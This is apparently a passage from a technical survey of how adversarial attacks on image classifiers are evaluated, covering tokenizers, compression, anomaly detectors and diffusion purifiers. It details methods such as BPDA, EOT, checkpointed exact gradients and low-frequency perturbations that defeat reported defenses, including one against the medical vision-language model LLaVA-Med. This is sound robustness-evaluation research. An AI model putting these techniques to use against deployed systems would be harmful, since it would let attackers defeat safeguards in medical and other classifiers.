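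In tests of simplified versions of the defense, adding the threshold and sign step raised accuracy under the direct attack from 38.48 to 61.28 percent, but under the transferred attack only from 37.95 to 39.53 percent. Most of the step's apparent benefit was therefore gradient masking. Randomly dropping responses reduced the masking. Without the random dropping, the defense kept 76.61 percent accuracy under the direct attack but only 34.68 percent under the transferred one.

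### Medical image tokenizers

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on two of the paths a tokenizer's output can take. On the reconstruction path, a decoder turns the tokens back into an image for a classifier. On the token path, a linear classifier takes the codebook vectors directly as input. The reconstruction path resembles the three-stage pipeline but has no separate foundation model.

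They tested four tokenizers. LlamaGen VQ-16 has one learned codebook and UniTok has eight. MedITok has the same design as UniTok but was trained on medical images. FSQ has no learned codebook and rounds each number in the code to the nearest of a set of fixed levels. The tasks were to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and cancer in close-up photographs of skin.

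The attacks differed in which parts of the system supplied the gradient:

- An attack on the classifier alone, with no tokenizer present, drove AUC to 0.00 at every budget. This established only that the classifiers were vulnerable.
- The full-pipeline attack used the correct diagnosis and a gradient through the encoder, codebook lookup, decoder and classifier.
- The label-free attack used only the tokenizer. It pushed each vector toward the nearest boundary of its cell and as far past it as possible.

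The table gives average AUC over the three kinds of image at a budget of 2/255.

| Tokenizer | Path | No attack | Full-pipeline attack | Label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | Reconstruction | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 |
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | Token | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | Reconstruction | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 |
| MedITok | Token | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | Reconstruction | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 |
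| UniTok | Token | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | Reconstruction | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| FSQ | Token | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

On the reconstruction path, the full-pipeline attack reduced AUC to at most 0.013 for all four tokenizers. An AUC near zero is worse than guessing and means the classifier scored nearly every sick patient below nearly every healthy one. The attacker could cause this by using the known diagnoses to push the two groups in opposite directions. The label-free attack's AUC of 0.239 on MedITok is more surprising, because that attack did not use the diagnoses. Perhaps pushing a vector far from its starting point tends to move it toward the other class.

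Loughzali and colleagues call this pattern path-dependence and conclude that no single number can describe a tokenizer's robustness. The results support this, but they don't show that the token path resists a fully informed attacker, because the full-pipeline attack followed the gradient through the decoder and image classifier, which the token path doesn't use. The token-path scores of 0.744 to 0.780 therefore measure how well an attack on one path transfers to the other.

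An attack designed for the token path can do much more damage. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested UniTok on ordinary photographs, with a classifier that read the codebook vectors. They ran AutoAttack at 2/255 and used the straight-through estimator for the lookup. Accuracy fell from between 67.3 and 99.2 percent to 0.0 percent on all three datasets.

They also found path-dependence in the opposite direction. In their example images, a targeted attack on the classifier changed UniTok's answer, but the decoded image still looked like the original and the classifier labeled it correctly.

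The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of damage. Loughzali and colleagues ran a control attack that stopped rewarding movement once a vector had crossed into a new cell. On MedITok, it changed 99.3 percent of tokens but left the token-path AUC at 0.868. The original label-free attack changed 98.6 percent and reduced the AUC to 0.239. It moved the vectors by 50.2 units, compared with 21.6 for the control. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that even failed attacks at 4/255 changed about 125 of the 128 tokens for an image.

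The bound on the identity's error helps explain this. The classifier's input is codebook vectors rather than token numbers, and neighboring cells have similar vectors, so crossing one boundary may change the features very little. When a vector moves much further than the width of a cell, its codebook entry moves by nearly the same amount, and the straight-through estimator becomes more accurate.

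Loughzali and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its image encoder. The label-free attack didn't use the question, the answer or the language model's gradient. Before the attack, the model had correctly answered 99 questions about the type of image or body part. Under attack, it got 59 percent of them right at 2/255 and 1 percent at 8/255. At 8/255, it also reported disease in all seven healthy retinas that it had judged healthy before the attack. The pneumonia question could not measure the attack's effect, because the model answered "no" for all 20 X-rays before any attack.

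The samples were small: 256 images of each kind for the main attacks, 128 for defenses and 20 for LLaVA-Med. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Effects as large as MedITok's drop are clear even with samples this small, but the small differences between attacks on FSQ may be noise.

The scale of the budgets is also in some doubt. The budgets in the main text apply to inputs scaled from −1 to 1, so 2/255 is one brightness level rather than two. Two appendix tables instead refer to a "pixel convention". Comparisons with other studies at the same ε could therefore be off by a factor of two.

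### Defending a tokenizer

None of the six defenses that Loughzali and colleagues tried protected both paths. Under the label-free attack at 8/255, adding random noise to the pixels raised MedITok's token-path AUC from 0.104 to 0.828 but barely helped LlamaGen VQ-16 or FSQ. Retraining the decoder raised MedITok's reconstruction-path AUC from 0.697 to 0.869 but could not help the token path, which doesn't use the decoder.

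Three of the defenses retrained the encoder, the decoder or both. In tests that reused adversarial images made against the undefended tokenizer, their reconstruction-path AUC was between 0.858 and 0.996. BPDA attacks on the defended systems reduced this AUC to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ, whose AUC was between 0.014 and 0.781 on retinal and skin images.

Loughzali and colleagues attribute the earlier scores to gradient obfuscation. That may be right, but reused images can also fail because retraining changed the network, even if its gradients are useful. An ordinary gradient attack on the retrained network would help distinguish the two explanations. The reported BPDA results also leave out pixel noise, so MedITok's recovery to 0.828 may not hold under an attack that averages over the noise.

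Another defense added noise at the quantization step and took a vote over repeated runs. It kept much of the clean AUC under the label-free attack, but its AUC fell to 0.000 under the full-pipeline attack. This method can also certify predictions, guaranteeing that changes below a certain size won't alter them. With FSQ, it certified at least 98 percent of the X-rays and retinal photographs, but accuracy was only 0.500. Half the patients in each test set had the disease, so a classifier that gave everyone the same answer would also score 0.500, and its predictions would never change.

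Bhagwatkar and colleagues had more success with adversarial fine-tuning. They retrained only the encoder and left the codebook and all later stages frozen. Let hᵢ(x) be the encoder's i-th vector before the lookup. For each training image, an attack looks for the change δ within the budget that maximizes

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ_new(x + δ) − hᵢ_old(x)‖²,

and training then adjusts the new encoder to make this distance small. The attack acts before the codebook lookup, so it needs no stand-in for that step. The training needs no labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one without changes to the rest of the system.

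The table gives UniTok's average accuracy on three sets of photographs under AutoAttack with the straight-through estimator.

| Budget used in fine-tuning | No attack (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |

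AutoAttack includes a method that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for these gains. The tests did not include a trained stand-in for the lookup, so a stronger attack might still lower the figures.

Retraining a whole system with labels worked better on the task it was trained for, but made the tokenizer less useful for other tasks. On ten easy ImageNet classes, a system built on another tokenizer, TiTok, had 79.4 percent accuracy under attack at 2/255 after full retraining, compared with 64.4 percent after encoder-only training. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the two resulting tokenizers for image retrieval, clean accuracy was 31.8 percent with the fully retrained tokenizer and 58.0 percent with the encoder-only one. In a separate timing test, training only the encoder was about 2.2 times as fast.

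The medical study adapted this defense, but its version failed under BPDA. The researchers trained it on 128 images per dataset, using attacks computed in advance, and they trained against movement across cell boundaries rather than total distance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million images, and computed new attacks throughout training as the encoder changed. The medical version's failure is therefore weak evidence against the original method, which neither study tested on medical images.

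### Realistic compression

Some compression models change the image too much for BPDA to approximate them with the identity. Realistic compression models, for example, discard detail and invent plausible replacements, such as new leaf textures for a tree. Räber and colleagues argue that such models can be an effective defense. They suggest that this process hides adversarial changes while keeping the rebuilt image close to the natural images the classifier learned from.

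The experiments compared several compression methods in front of an ImageNet classifier, with no separate foundation model. Hyperprior is designed for low pixel error, HiFiC is a related model that produces more realistic images, and CRDR has an adjustable level of realism. The fourth method is JPEG, whose "direct" gradient was computed by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation.

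They also trained a U-Net to stand in for each of these models by reproducing its compressed and rebuilt version of an image, with or without added noise. The attack used the real compression in the forward pass and the U-Net in the backward pass. The figures below are for ε = 4/255.

| Compression | No attack (%) | Direct gradient (%) | Identity (%) | U-Net stand-in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
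| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior looked almost perfectly robust when the attacker used Hyperprior's own gradient. Random numbers worked about as well, so the gradient contained almost no useful information. The apparent protection disappeared when the attacker used the U-Net instead.

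Against HiFiC and CRDR, the direct gradient worked better than either stand-in. The identity did poorly, as expected for models that generate new detail. The U-Net may have done poorly because it learned to match the compression model's outputs, and two functions can have similar outputs but different derivatives. The U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the direct-gradient attack for 10, so the comparison if anything favored the U-Net.

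The direct attack on CRDR needed far more than 10 steps to reach its full effect. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy with high realism fell from 36.10 percent after 10 steps to 23.30 percent after 50 and 19.22 percent after 400. With low realism, accuracy after 400 steps was 7.68 percent. Realism still seems to help, and not only by improving clean accuracy, because after 400 steps the high-realism version kept about 31 percent of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version kept about 17 percent.

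Räber and colleagues say that gradient masking does not explain this advantage. They found that the loss around an attacked image had a standard deviation of 0.316 with high realism and 0.334 with low realism. They also point out that a 400-step attack at 16/255 reduced accuracy with high realism to 1.30 percent, so the gradients were of some use.

These tests suggest that realism does not add masking, but they don't rule out masking in CRDR itself. The standard deviation for the classifier alone was only 0.054. At 16/255, the U-Net reduced accuracy with high realism to 7.98 percent, compared with 13.93 percent after 10 steps with the direct gradient. At 8/255, a gradient from CRDR with a lower realism setting worked slightly better than the correct gradient. According to the paper's appendix, CRDR retains some masking that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome. A query-based attack on the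 complete system would have been a useful test.

The same paper includes a clear case of gradient masking caused by repeated compression. When a defense applied JPEG 50 times, an attack at 8/255 that computed its gradient through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.92 percent, while an attack that used the gradient of a single round reduced it to 7.10 percent. One round approximates 50 well because compressing an image again in the same way changes it little, whereas a gradient that passes through 50 approximate steps can end up pointing in the wrong direction.

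Realistic compression also failed to help already robust classifiers. Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of eleven leading adversarially trained models, and accuracy under attack fell for every one. The best model's accuracy dropped from 70.66 to 66.76 percent at 4/255. Compression may discard features that these classifiers rely on, so a builder can't assume that combining the two defenses will improve robustness.

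### A stand-in for nearest-neighbor search

The step without a useful gradient can also come after the foundation model. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) studies a system that finds defects in manufactured objects. The system stores DINOv2's patch features from one to eight normal images. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored one and averages the largest 1 percent of these distances. DINOv2 stays frozen, and there is no autoencoder.

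Khan and Krawczyk argue that the distance to the nearest stored patch gives an attacker a noisy gradient because which patch is nearest keeps changing. They used 50 other normal images to train a small three-layer network that takes a patch's features and predicts this distance. The predictions ranked patches in much the same order as the real distances, with a rank correlation above 0.85 in every category.

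The attack backpropagated the stand-in's gradient through DINOv2 to the pixels. It raised the predicted distance for normal patches and lowered it for defective ones. With four stored images and ε = 8/255, it reduced the real detector's AUC from 97.5 to 25.8 percent on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of product photographs. Although the stand-in had learned only from normal images, it was accurate enough for the attack to reverse most of the detector's rankings.

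Khan and Krawczyk then added a defense that scores eight slightly shifted copies of the image, takes the median for each patch, and uses another small network to move altered features back toward clean ones. Under the original attack, AUC recovered to 76.2 percent on MVTec-AD and 61.8 percent on a second collection, VisA.

They also ran an adaptive attack that included the defense, using BPDA for the shifts and averaging each gradient over ten random shifts. It lowered AUC on MVTec-AD to 67.1 percent, which they take as evidence that the defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients. On VisA, AUC was 62.5 percent under the adaptive attack, slightly higher than under the original attack. An adaptive attacker could also have used the original attack, so the new gradient was not the best available. Ten random shifts per step may have been too few, or BPDA's approximation of the shifts may have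 been inaccurate.

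## Long and random purification steps

A diffusion purifier uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. It runs this large network many times and adds random noise along the way, so it is one of the hardest front ends to attack with gradients. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues published in 2022, places a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier and retrains neither. Researchers have mostly tested these purifiers without a separate foundation model between the purifier and the classifier.

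### Adding noise and removing it

The purifier first mixes the image x with random noise z:

u_T = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

The builder chooses a, a number between 0 and 1, and each entry of z comes from a standard normal distribution. The purifier then removes the noise in T small steps, from u_T down to u₀:

uₜ₋₁ = (uₜ − bₜ · n(uₜ, t)) / √αₜ + σₜ zₜ

The network n estimates the noise in uₜ, and a fixed schedule sets αₜ, bₜ and σₜ. Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise zₜ. The classifier receives u₀. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 steps.

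*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes a trade-off in how much noise to add. More noise makes attacked and clean images harder to tell apart, but it also erases details the classifier needs.

With Lee and Kim's noise schedule, 100 steps give a ≈ 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, five times a perturbation budget of 8. This hides the attack in any single pixel value, but not in the image as a whole. A change that uses the full budget on every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 443 levels, while the noise typically moves the image only about 41 levels in that direction. The denoising network therefore has to remove the attack.

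Energy-based purifiers work differently. They use a network U that assigns natural images a low value, called the energy, and they repeatedly move the image toward lower energy while adding noise:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − (η²/2) ∇U(uₖ) + η zₖ

Here η controls the step size. One such defense, from 2021, takes 1,500 steps.

### Fitting the gradient into memory

Backpropagation stores values from every layer, so a purifier that runs its network 100 times needs about 100 times the memory of a single run. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that standard backpropagation ran out of memory before reaching 30 steps on their GPU with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images.

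Many early tests avoided differentiating through the purifier by using BPDA, with the identity replacing the whole purifier in the backward pass. DiffPure instead used the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous process and computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction. This method needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but errors from the numerical solver make it approximate in practice.

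Lee and Kim measured the effect of these errors on SODEF, a defense small enough to backpropagate through directly. Accuracy was 57.76 percent when the attack used the adjoint method and 49.28 percent when it used direct backpropagation. The classifier without SODEF scored 53.69 percent, so SODEF appeared to help under the adjoint attack although it actually made the classifier slightly less robust.

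One way to attack DiffPure is to use a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. An attacker might replace 100 steps with 10, backpropagate through the shorter process, and then test the finished image on the full purifier. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38 percent under PGD with the adjoint method and 46.84 percent with the surrogate.

DiffAttack adds a second loss to help with faint gradients. Let vₜ be the image after t steps of adding noise, and uₜ the image at the matching point on the way back. The attack maximizes

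L + λ · Eₜ[ w(t) · d(vₜ, uₜ) ],

where d is a distance, w(t) weights the steps and λ sets the importance of the extra term. Like GRILL, the attack on autoencoders described earlier, it gives the attacker a signal from the middle of the chain. Kang and colleagues reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88 percent, compared with 70.64 percent under the adjoint attack of DiffPure's designers.

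Their results also show the limits of a common test for gradient masking, which checks whether attacks that use no gradients beat those that do. Two gradient-free attacks, SPSA and Square Attack, left DiffPure with 83.37 and 82.81 percent accuracy. The adjoint attack lowered accuracy further, so the test showed no sign of masking, even though the attack's result was still far from the worst case.

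### Checkpointing

Checkpointing computes the exact gradient, apart from rounding, without storing every layer's values. The attacker saves only the image between steps and recalculates the rest when needed. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to uₜ, and let Jₜ be the Jacobian of the step from uₜ to uₜ₋₁. The chain rule gives

gₜ = Jₜᵀ gₜ₋₁.

For a pipeline with a diffusion purifier, a foundation model and a classifier, the procedure is:

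1. Run the purifier with gradient recording off, and save every uₜ and zₜ.
2. Run the foundation model and classifier on u₀ with recording on. Compute g₀ and free the memory.
3. For t = 1 up to T, recompute uₜ₋₁ from the saved uₜ and zₜ with recording on. Use the recursion to get gₜ, then free the memory again.
4. Multiply g_T by √a to get the gradient with respect to the original image.

The memory holds the internal values of only one denoising step at a time. Papers often call this constant memory, although the saved images still take up space. For CIFAR-10, 100 images and their noise values need only about 2.5 megabytes. This approach let Kang and colleagues backpropagate through 1,000 steps.

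Checkpointing slows the attack because the attacker runs each step forward twice. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that it roughly doubled the time per gradient on an energy-based purifier. Without checkpointing, the attack ran out of memory after 150 steps, even with a single CIFAR-10 image.

A full attack takes a lot of computation either way. With 100 attack steps, 20 random runs per step and 100 denoising steps per run, each image needs 200,000 forward passes through the denoising network, and checkpointing repeats all of them. On the hardware that Du and colleagues used, the attack with checkpointing took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 minutes for the adjoint method and 4 for the surrogate.

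### Averaging over random runs

Against a random purifier, the attacker looks for a change that works well on average. Let r stand for all the random values in one run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of the average loss from N runs:

∇ₓ E_r[ L(C(F(A(x, r))), y) ] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(C(F(A(x, rᵢ))), y)

In a variant, Du and colleagues average the classifier's scores over the runs and compute the loss once from that average.

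The random error in the estimate is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many runs halve it. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1, and single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. One run gives the correct sign 58 percent of the time, an average of 20 runs 81 percent, and an average of 128 runs 99 percent. PGD uses only the sign, so an attacker who relies on single runs would move about two in five such values the wrong way.

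In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect on real purifiers. Under 20 steps of PGD, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 69.04 percent with one run per step to 55.96 percent with ten. The accuracy of GDMP, which uses the original image to guide each denoising step, fell from 53.13 to 40.97 percent.

In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu computed the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each value of N and compared the results. The disagreement fell sharply as N increased, then leveled off at about 64 runs. Earlier studies had typically used 10 to 20 runs. Processing the runs in parallel makes larger numbers practical. In *DiffBreak*, a gradient from 128 runs took about 53 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for a single run.

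Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. If the attack code leaves out part of the purifier's derivative, more runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

### Exact gradients against three purifiers

Du and colleagues combined checkpointing with EOT to attack three purifiers, each in front of the same classifier. They attacked each purifier on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255, 100 attack steps and 20 random runs per step. They saved each finished image, purified it 50 more times and classified it by its average scores.

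| Attack | DiffPure (%) | Discrete diffusion purifier (%) | Energy-based purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.33 | 90.79 | 84.51 |
| PGD with the identity as stand-in (BPDA) | 86.08 | 76.47 | 49.80 |
| DiffAttack | 61.57 | 67.65 | not tested |
| PGD with the surrogate process | 50.59 | not tested | not tested |
| PGD with exact gradients | 41.76 | 35.48 | 6.08 |

For DiffPure, the identity made a weak attack look like strong evidence of robustness. With exact gradients, accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, was 42.75 percent, compared with the 70.64 percent reported in the DiffPure paper. Some of this gap could come from different test images and from averaging over 50 purifications. But accuracy was still only 45.69 percent when Du and colleagues purified each finished image once. With 510 images, the margin of sampling error is about 4 points,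 too small to explain the gap.

On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, attacks using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22 percent with one classifier and 34 percent with another. The DiffPure paper had reported 40.93 and 44.39 percent. These tests used only 100 images, so the figures are less certain.

Because BPDA is a weak attack, it may also overstate the robustness of newer defenses. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists a robust accuracy of 70.51 percent under BPDA with EOT for ADBM, a diffusion purifier from 2025. This is an upper limit, and ADBM's actual robust accuracy may be much lower, since DiffPure's much higher figure under BPDA fell by more than half when the attack used exact gradients.

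DiffAttack's result for DiffPure was 46.88 percent in its own paper and 61.57 percent in this test, partly because the testers counted success differently. A random purifier sometimes causes an error by chance, so if an attack stops at the first error and counts it as a success, a new run may classify the same image correctly. Du and colleagues therefore tested saved images with fresh noise.

Exact gradients also remove much of the reason for DiffAttack's extra loss. Du et al. and Kassis et al. both say that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method on DiffPure. When Kassis et al. used exact gradients without the extra loss, accuracy fell to 48.05 percent after 10 attack steps, close to DiffAttack's reported figure. On ImageNet, adding the extra loss to exact gradients weakened the attack. With a majority vote over eight purifications, accuracy was 42.21 percent with the extra loss and 32.81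 percent without it.

### The energy-based result

The energy-based defense was originally reported to have 54.90 percent robust accuracy under BPDA. The 6.08 percent in the table comes from a retrained version, which Du and colleagues needed because the original gives an attacker almost no useful derivative. (Mitch Hill, one of the MEFA paper's three authors, also helped design the original defense.)

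The Jacobian of one energy step is

J = I − (η²/2) ∇²U,

where ∇²U contains the second derivatives of the energy. The original network used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. A network built from linear layers and such functions has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so J = I. The exact gradient is then the same as the one from BPDA with the identity, and checkpointing cannot improve it.

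Du and colleagues retrained the network with a smooth activation of nearly the same shape. The retrained network's accuracy was 49.80 percent under BPDA and 6.08 percent under an attack with exact gradients. BPDA's identity approximation can therefore make an attack much weaker when the energy has useful second derivatives.

It does not directly measure the original defense, which scored 53.5 percent when Du and colleagues retested it with BPDA. They list purifiers with non-smooth activations as future work. An attacker could run the original network forward and use the smooth activation only when computing the gradient, or make adversarial images on the smooth version and submit them to the original.

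### Errors in exact-gradient code

Checkpointing gives the correct gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. DiffBreak identifies several mistakes in earlier code:

- **Mismatched times.** A popular library for solving these equations stores time in a different numerical format from some checkpointing code. The rounding differences add up over many steps. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error was about as large as the gradient itself at DiffPure's standard setting.
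- **Missing guidance.** GDMP compares the image at each step with the original input, so the input affects the output by more than one route. Earlier attacks followed only the main route. In one test the error was more than 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient.
- **Mixed step sizes.** DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, stored images from the full purifier but computed gradients as if the steps between them had been larger.
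- **Changed calculations.** GPU software can choose a different method for the same layer when it repeats a step. This caused only a small error, and a software setting removed it.

Omitting the guidance gradients especially distorted tests of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67 percent accuracy under attack. When Kassis and colleagues included these gradients, they measured 25.78 percent by majority vote over 128 purifications.

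Liu and colleagues had also used checkpointing in their 2024 study of DiffPure. They purified each finished image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any run led to a wrong classification. Under this rule, accuracy was 56.25 percent against their attack and 30.86 percent against DiffBreak's code. Both attacks used about ten runs per gradient, so a larger EOT sample does not explain the difference.

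An attacker can check for many of these mistakes by comparing each recomputed image with the saved one. In DiffBreak, the two match exactly at every step. This comparison cannot detect a missing gradient route, such as the one through guidance, so the attacker also needs the finite-difference test described earlier.

### Does the attack steer the purifier?

Supporters of diffusion purification argue that its outputs should be natural images, because a good diffusion model has learned their distribution. An attacker would then have to find a change that the purifier doesn't remove. Kassis and colleagues argue instead that a gradient attack makes the purifier itself generate adversarial images.

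In simplified form, let q(u | x) be the probability density of output u when the input is x, and let e(u) be the classifier's probability of error on u. The system's expected error is

Q(x) = ∫ e(u) q(u | x) du,

and its gradient is

∇ₓ Q = ∫ e(u) ∇ₓ q(u | x) du.

The error e(u) for a given output u doesn't depend on x, so the attacker can raise Q only by making the purifier more likely to produce outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues show that averaging gradients over many random runs, as EOT does, estimates ∇ₓ Q.

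The attacker changes the purifier's input, and the purifier then produces a different range of outputs with its weights unchanged. The paper's theorem describes this as modifying the purifier's parameters, which have a subscript x to indicate that the purifier's behavior depends on its input.

The mathematics is correct under the paper's smoothness assumptions, but it does not prove that diffusion purifiers are vulnerable. It applies equally to a purifier that ignores its input and always draws from the same set of pictures, where ∇ₓ q is zero and the attacker can do nothing. Only experiments can show whether a small change to x can shift a particular purifier's outputs enough to cause errors.

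The theorem also does not show that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier, because the classifier's errors determine which outputs the attacker wants to make more likely, and in practice the gradient passes through both networks. The theorem does give a good reason not to treat the purifier as a fixed filter that attackers can only evade. It also explains why an ordinary attack with accurate gradients may need no special loss for the purifier.

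### Scoring a random defense

Suppose that p is the probability that the system makes an error on one random purification of a given image. The image's score depends heavily on how the tester combines several runs:

| Error rate p for one run | One run is correct | All 10 runs are correct | Majority of 11 runs is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 92% |
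| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

Kassis and colleagues measured attack success on 256 CIFAR-10 images under two rules. The "any error" rule counts an attack as successful if even one purification leads to a wrong answer, while the "majority" rule requires the most common answer to be wrong. They used ε = 8/255 and a larger classifier than the one in MEFA's tests. The attack ran for up to 100 steps, checked its image at each step, and stopped when it succeeded.

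| Purifications per check | DiffPure, any error (%) | DiffPure, majority (%) | GDMP, any error (%) | GDMP, majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16 | 35.16 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| 128 | 17.58 | 47.72 | 5.47 | 32.81 |

MEFA's 41.76 percent for DiffPure and DiffBreak's 17.19 percent measure different things. MEFA averages the scores from 50 fresh purifications of one saved image. For its lower figure, DiffBreak counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications at any step leads to an error, which gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances. DiffBreak's majority figures of 39.45 and 47.72 percent are closer to MEFA's result in both what they measure and their value, although the classifiers and test images differ.

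Averaging over many purifications gives a more repeatable result. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. When they purified each attacked image once, DiffPure's accuracy ranged from 48.33 to 58.33 percent. With 50 purifications per image, it ranged from 55.00 to 58.33 percent. But the second range is for a system that combines many runs, whereas DiffPure normally purifies an image once and classifies the result.

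The any-error rule is more realistic when an attacker can keep resubmitting an image. A spammer, for example, can resend a message that fails the first time, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts will treat it as new. DiffHammer assumes a login system that blocks the attacker after about ten attempts.

Even for such an attacker, the 17.19 percent figure needs a baseline, because purification sometimes causes errors on clean images too. A system that misclassifies a clean image in 1 percent of runs will almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 runs. DiffBreak measured the clean accuracy for this rule, 89.06 percent, by purifying each image only once, so comparing the two figures does not separate the effect of the attack from the effect of trying many times.

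A fairer test would save the finished image, use fresh runs to estimate p, the chance of an error in one submission, and report 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one error in k submissions. The tester would do the same for clean images. The tester would have to calculate this for each image before averaging, because a few unreliable images can raise the average p without making the others easier to attack.

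A builder can also add majority voting to the defense. Kassis and colleagues took 5.29 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image and only 6.54 seconds to purify ten, because a GPU can process several copies together. Using 128 copies took 26.53 seconds. An attacker can resubmit an image to a voting system too, but if p is well below 50 percent, voting makes each attempt much less likely to succeed.

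### When the attacker knows the noise

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the exact random values the purifier will use, which they call the deterministic white-box setting. White-box attackers are not usually assumed to know these values, but the setting could be realistic if the attacker can predict the seed of the random number generator.

One study compared two purifiers on CIFAR-10. The first adds noise at the start and during every denoising step, and the second adds it only at the start. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept a substantial part. The first lost most of its robustness only when the attacker also knew the noise added during the denoising steps.

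Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and have little ability to remove adversarial changes. The experiment supports this when the random values are fixed, since an attacker can usually find a harmful change for any given set. But a change that works for one set often fails for another, so the randomness still protects against an ordinary white-box attacker with few attempts.

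Given this result, Liu and colleagues propose improving purifiers by training the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes as well as random noise. They argue that builders should work on the model's ability to remove adversarial changes separately from randomness, since the two protect in different ways.

### Purifiers that optimize the image

Some newer purifiers treat cleaning as an optimization problem. They define a guidance loss G that is low for clean-looking images, then repeatedly adjust the input to reduce it:

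uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − η ∇G(uₖ)

To attack such a purifier, an attacker must backpropagate through the whole optimization. The Jacobian of one step is I − η∇²G, which contains second derivatives, as in the energy-based defense. By default, PyTorch returns ∇G without a record of how it depends on the image. The attack code then treats ∇G as a constant and replaces the Jacobian with the identity.

Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, which uses the foundation model CLIP to guide purification. The reported accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 were 91.1 and 88.0 percent. When Wesego and Rooshenas included the missing derivatives, both accuracies fell to 0.0 percent.

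Their own purifier, TARO, combines a diffusion model's predictions at different noise levels. A prediction from a very noisy image captures the overall structure, while one from a less noisy image keeps more detail. In the two-level version, TARO moves the image toward

u_coarse + γ (u_fine − u_coarse).

If γ is 1, the target is the detailed prediction. A value above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, and 1.5 worked best against L-infinity attacks when the purifier used no extra regularization. A second version, TARO-2-AA, also uses a model that has learned from generated attacks what adversarial changes look like.

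TARO-2 had an accuracy of 88.27 percent in the main PGD test, which used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the optimization. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with EOT through the full process on 128 images, TARO-2 scored 71.09 percent and TARO-2-AA scored 87.50 percent. The 17-point drop for TARO-2 shows that the first test was far from the worst case, but it can't be attributed to the gradient alone because the attack also changed.

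They also checked a possible source of masking. TARO treats its target as fixed while it updates the image. If the attack code does the same, the gradient omits the diffusion model's response to the attack. Removing this feature from TARO-2 lowered accuracy under the main PGD test only slightly, from 88.27 to 86.51 percent. But removing the feature also changes the purifier's updates, so this partly tested a different defense.

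### Low-frequency changes

DiffBreak includes a stronger attack against systems that use majority voting. The attack is based on the idea that a purifier's noise easily covers changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next. It therefore passes the image through filters that blend neighboring pixels, and learns separate filter weights for each pixel. This produces smooth, low-frequency changes that survive more of the random runs.

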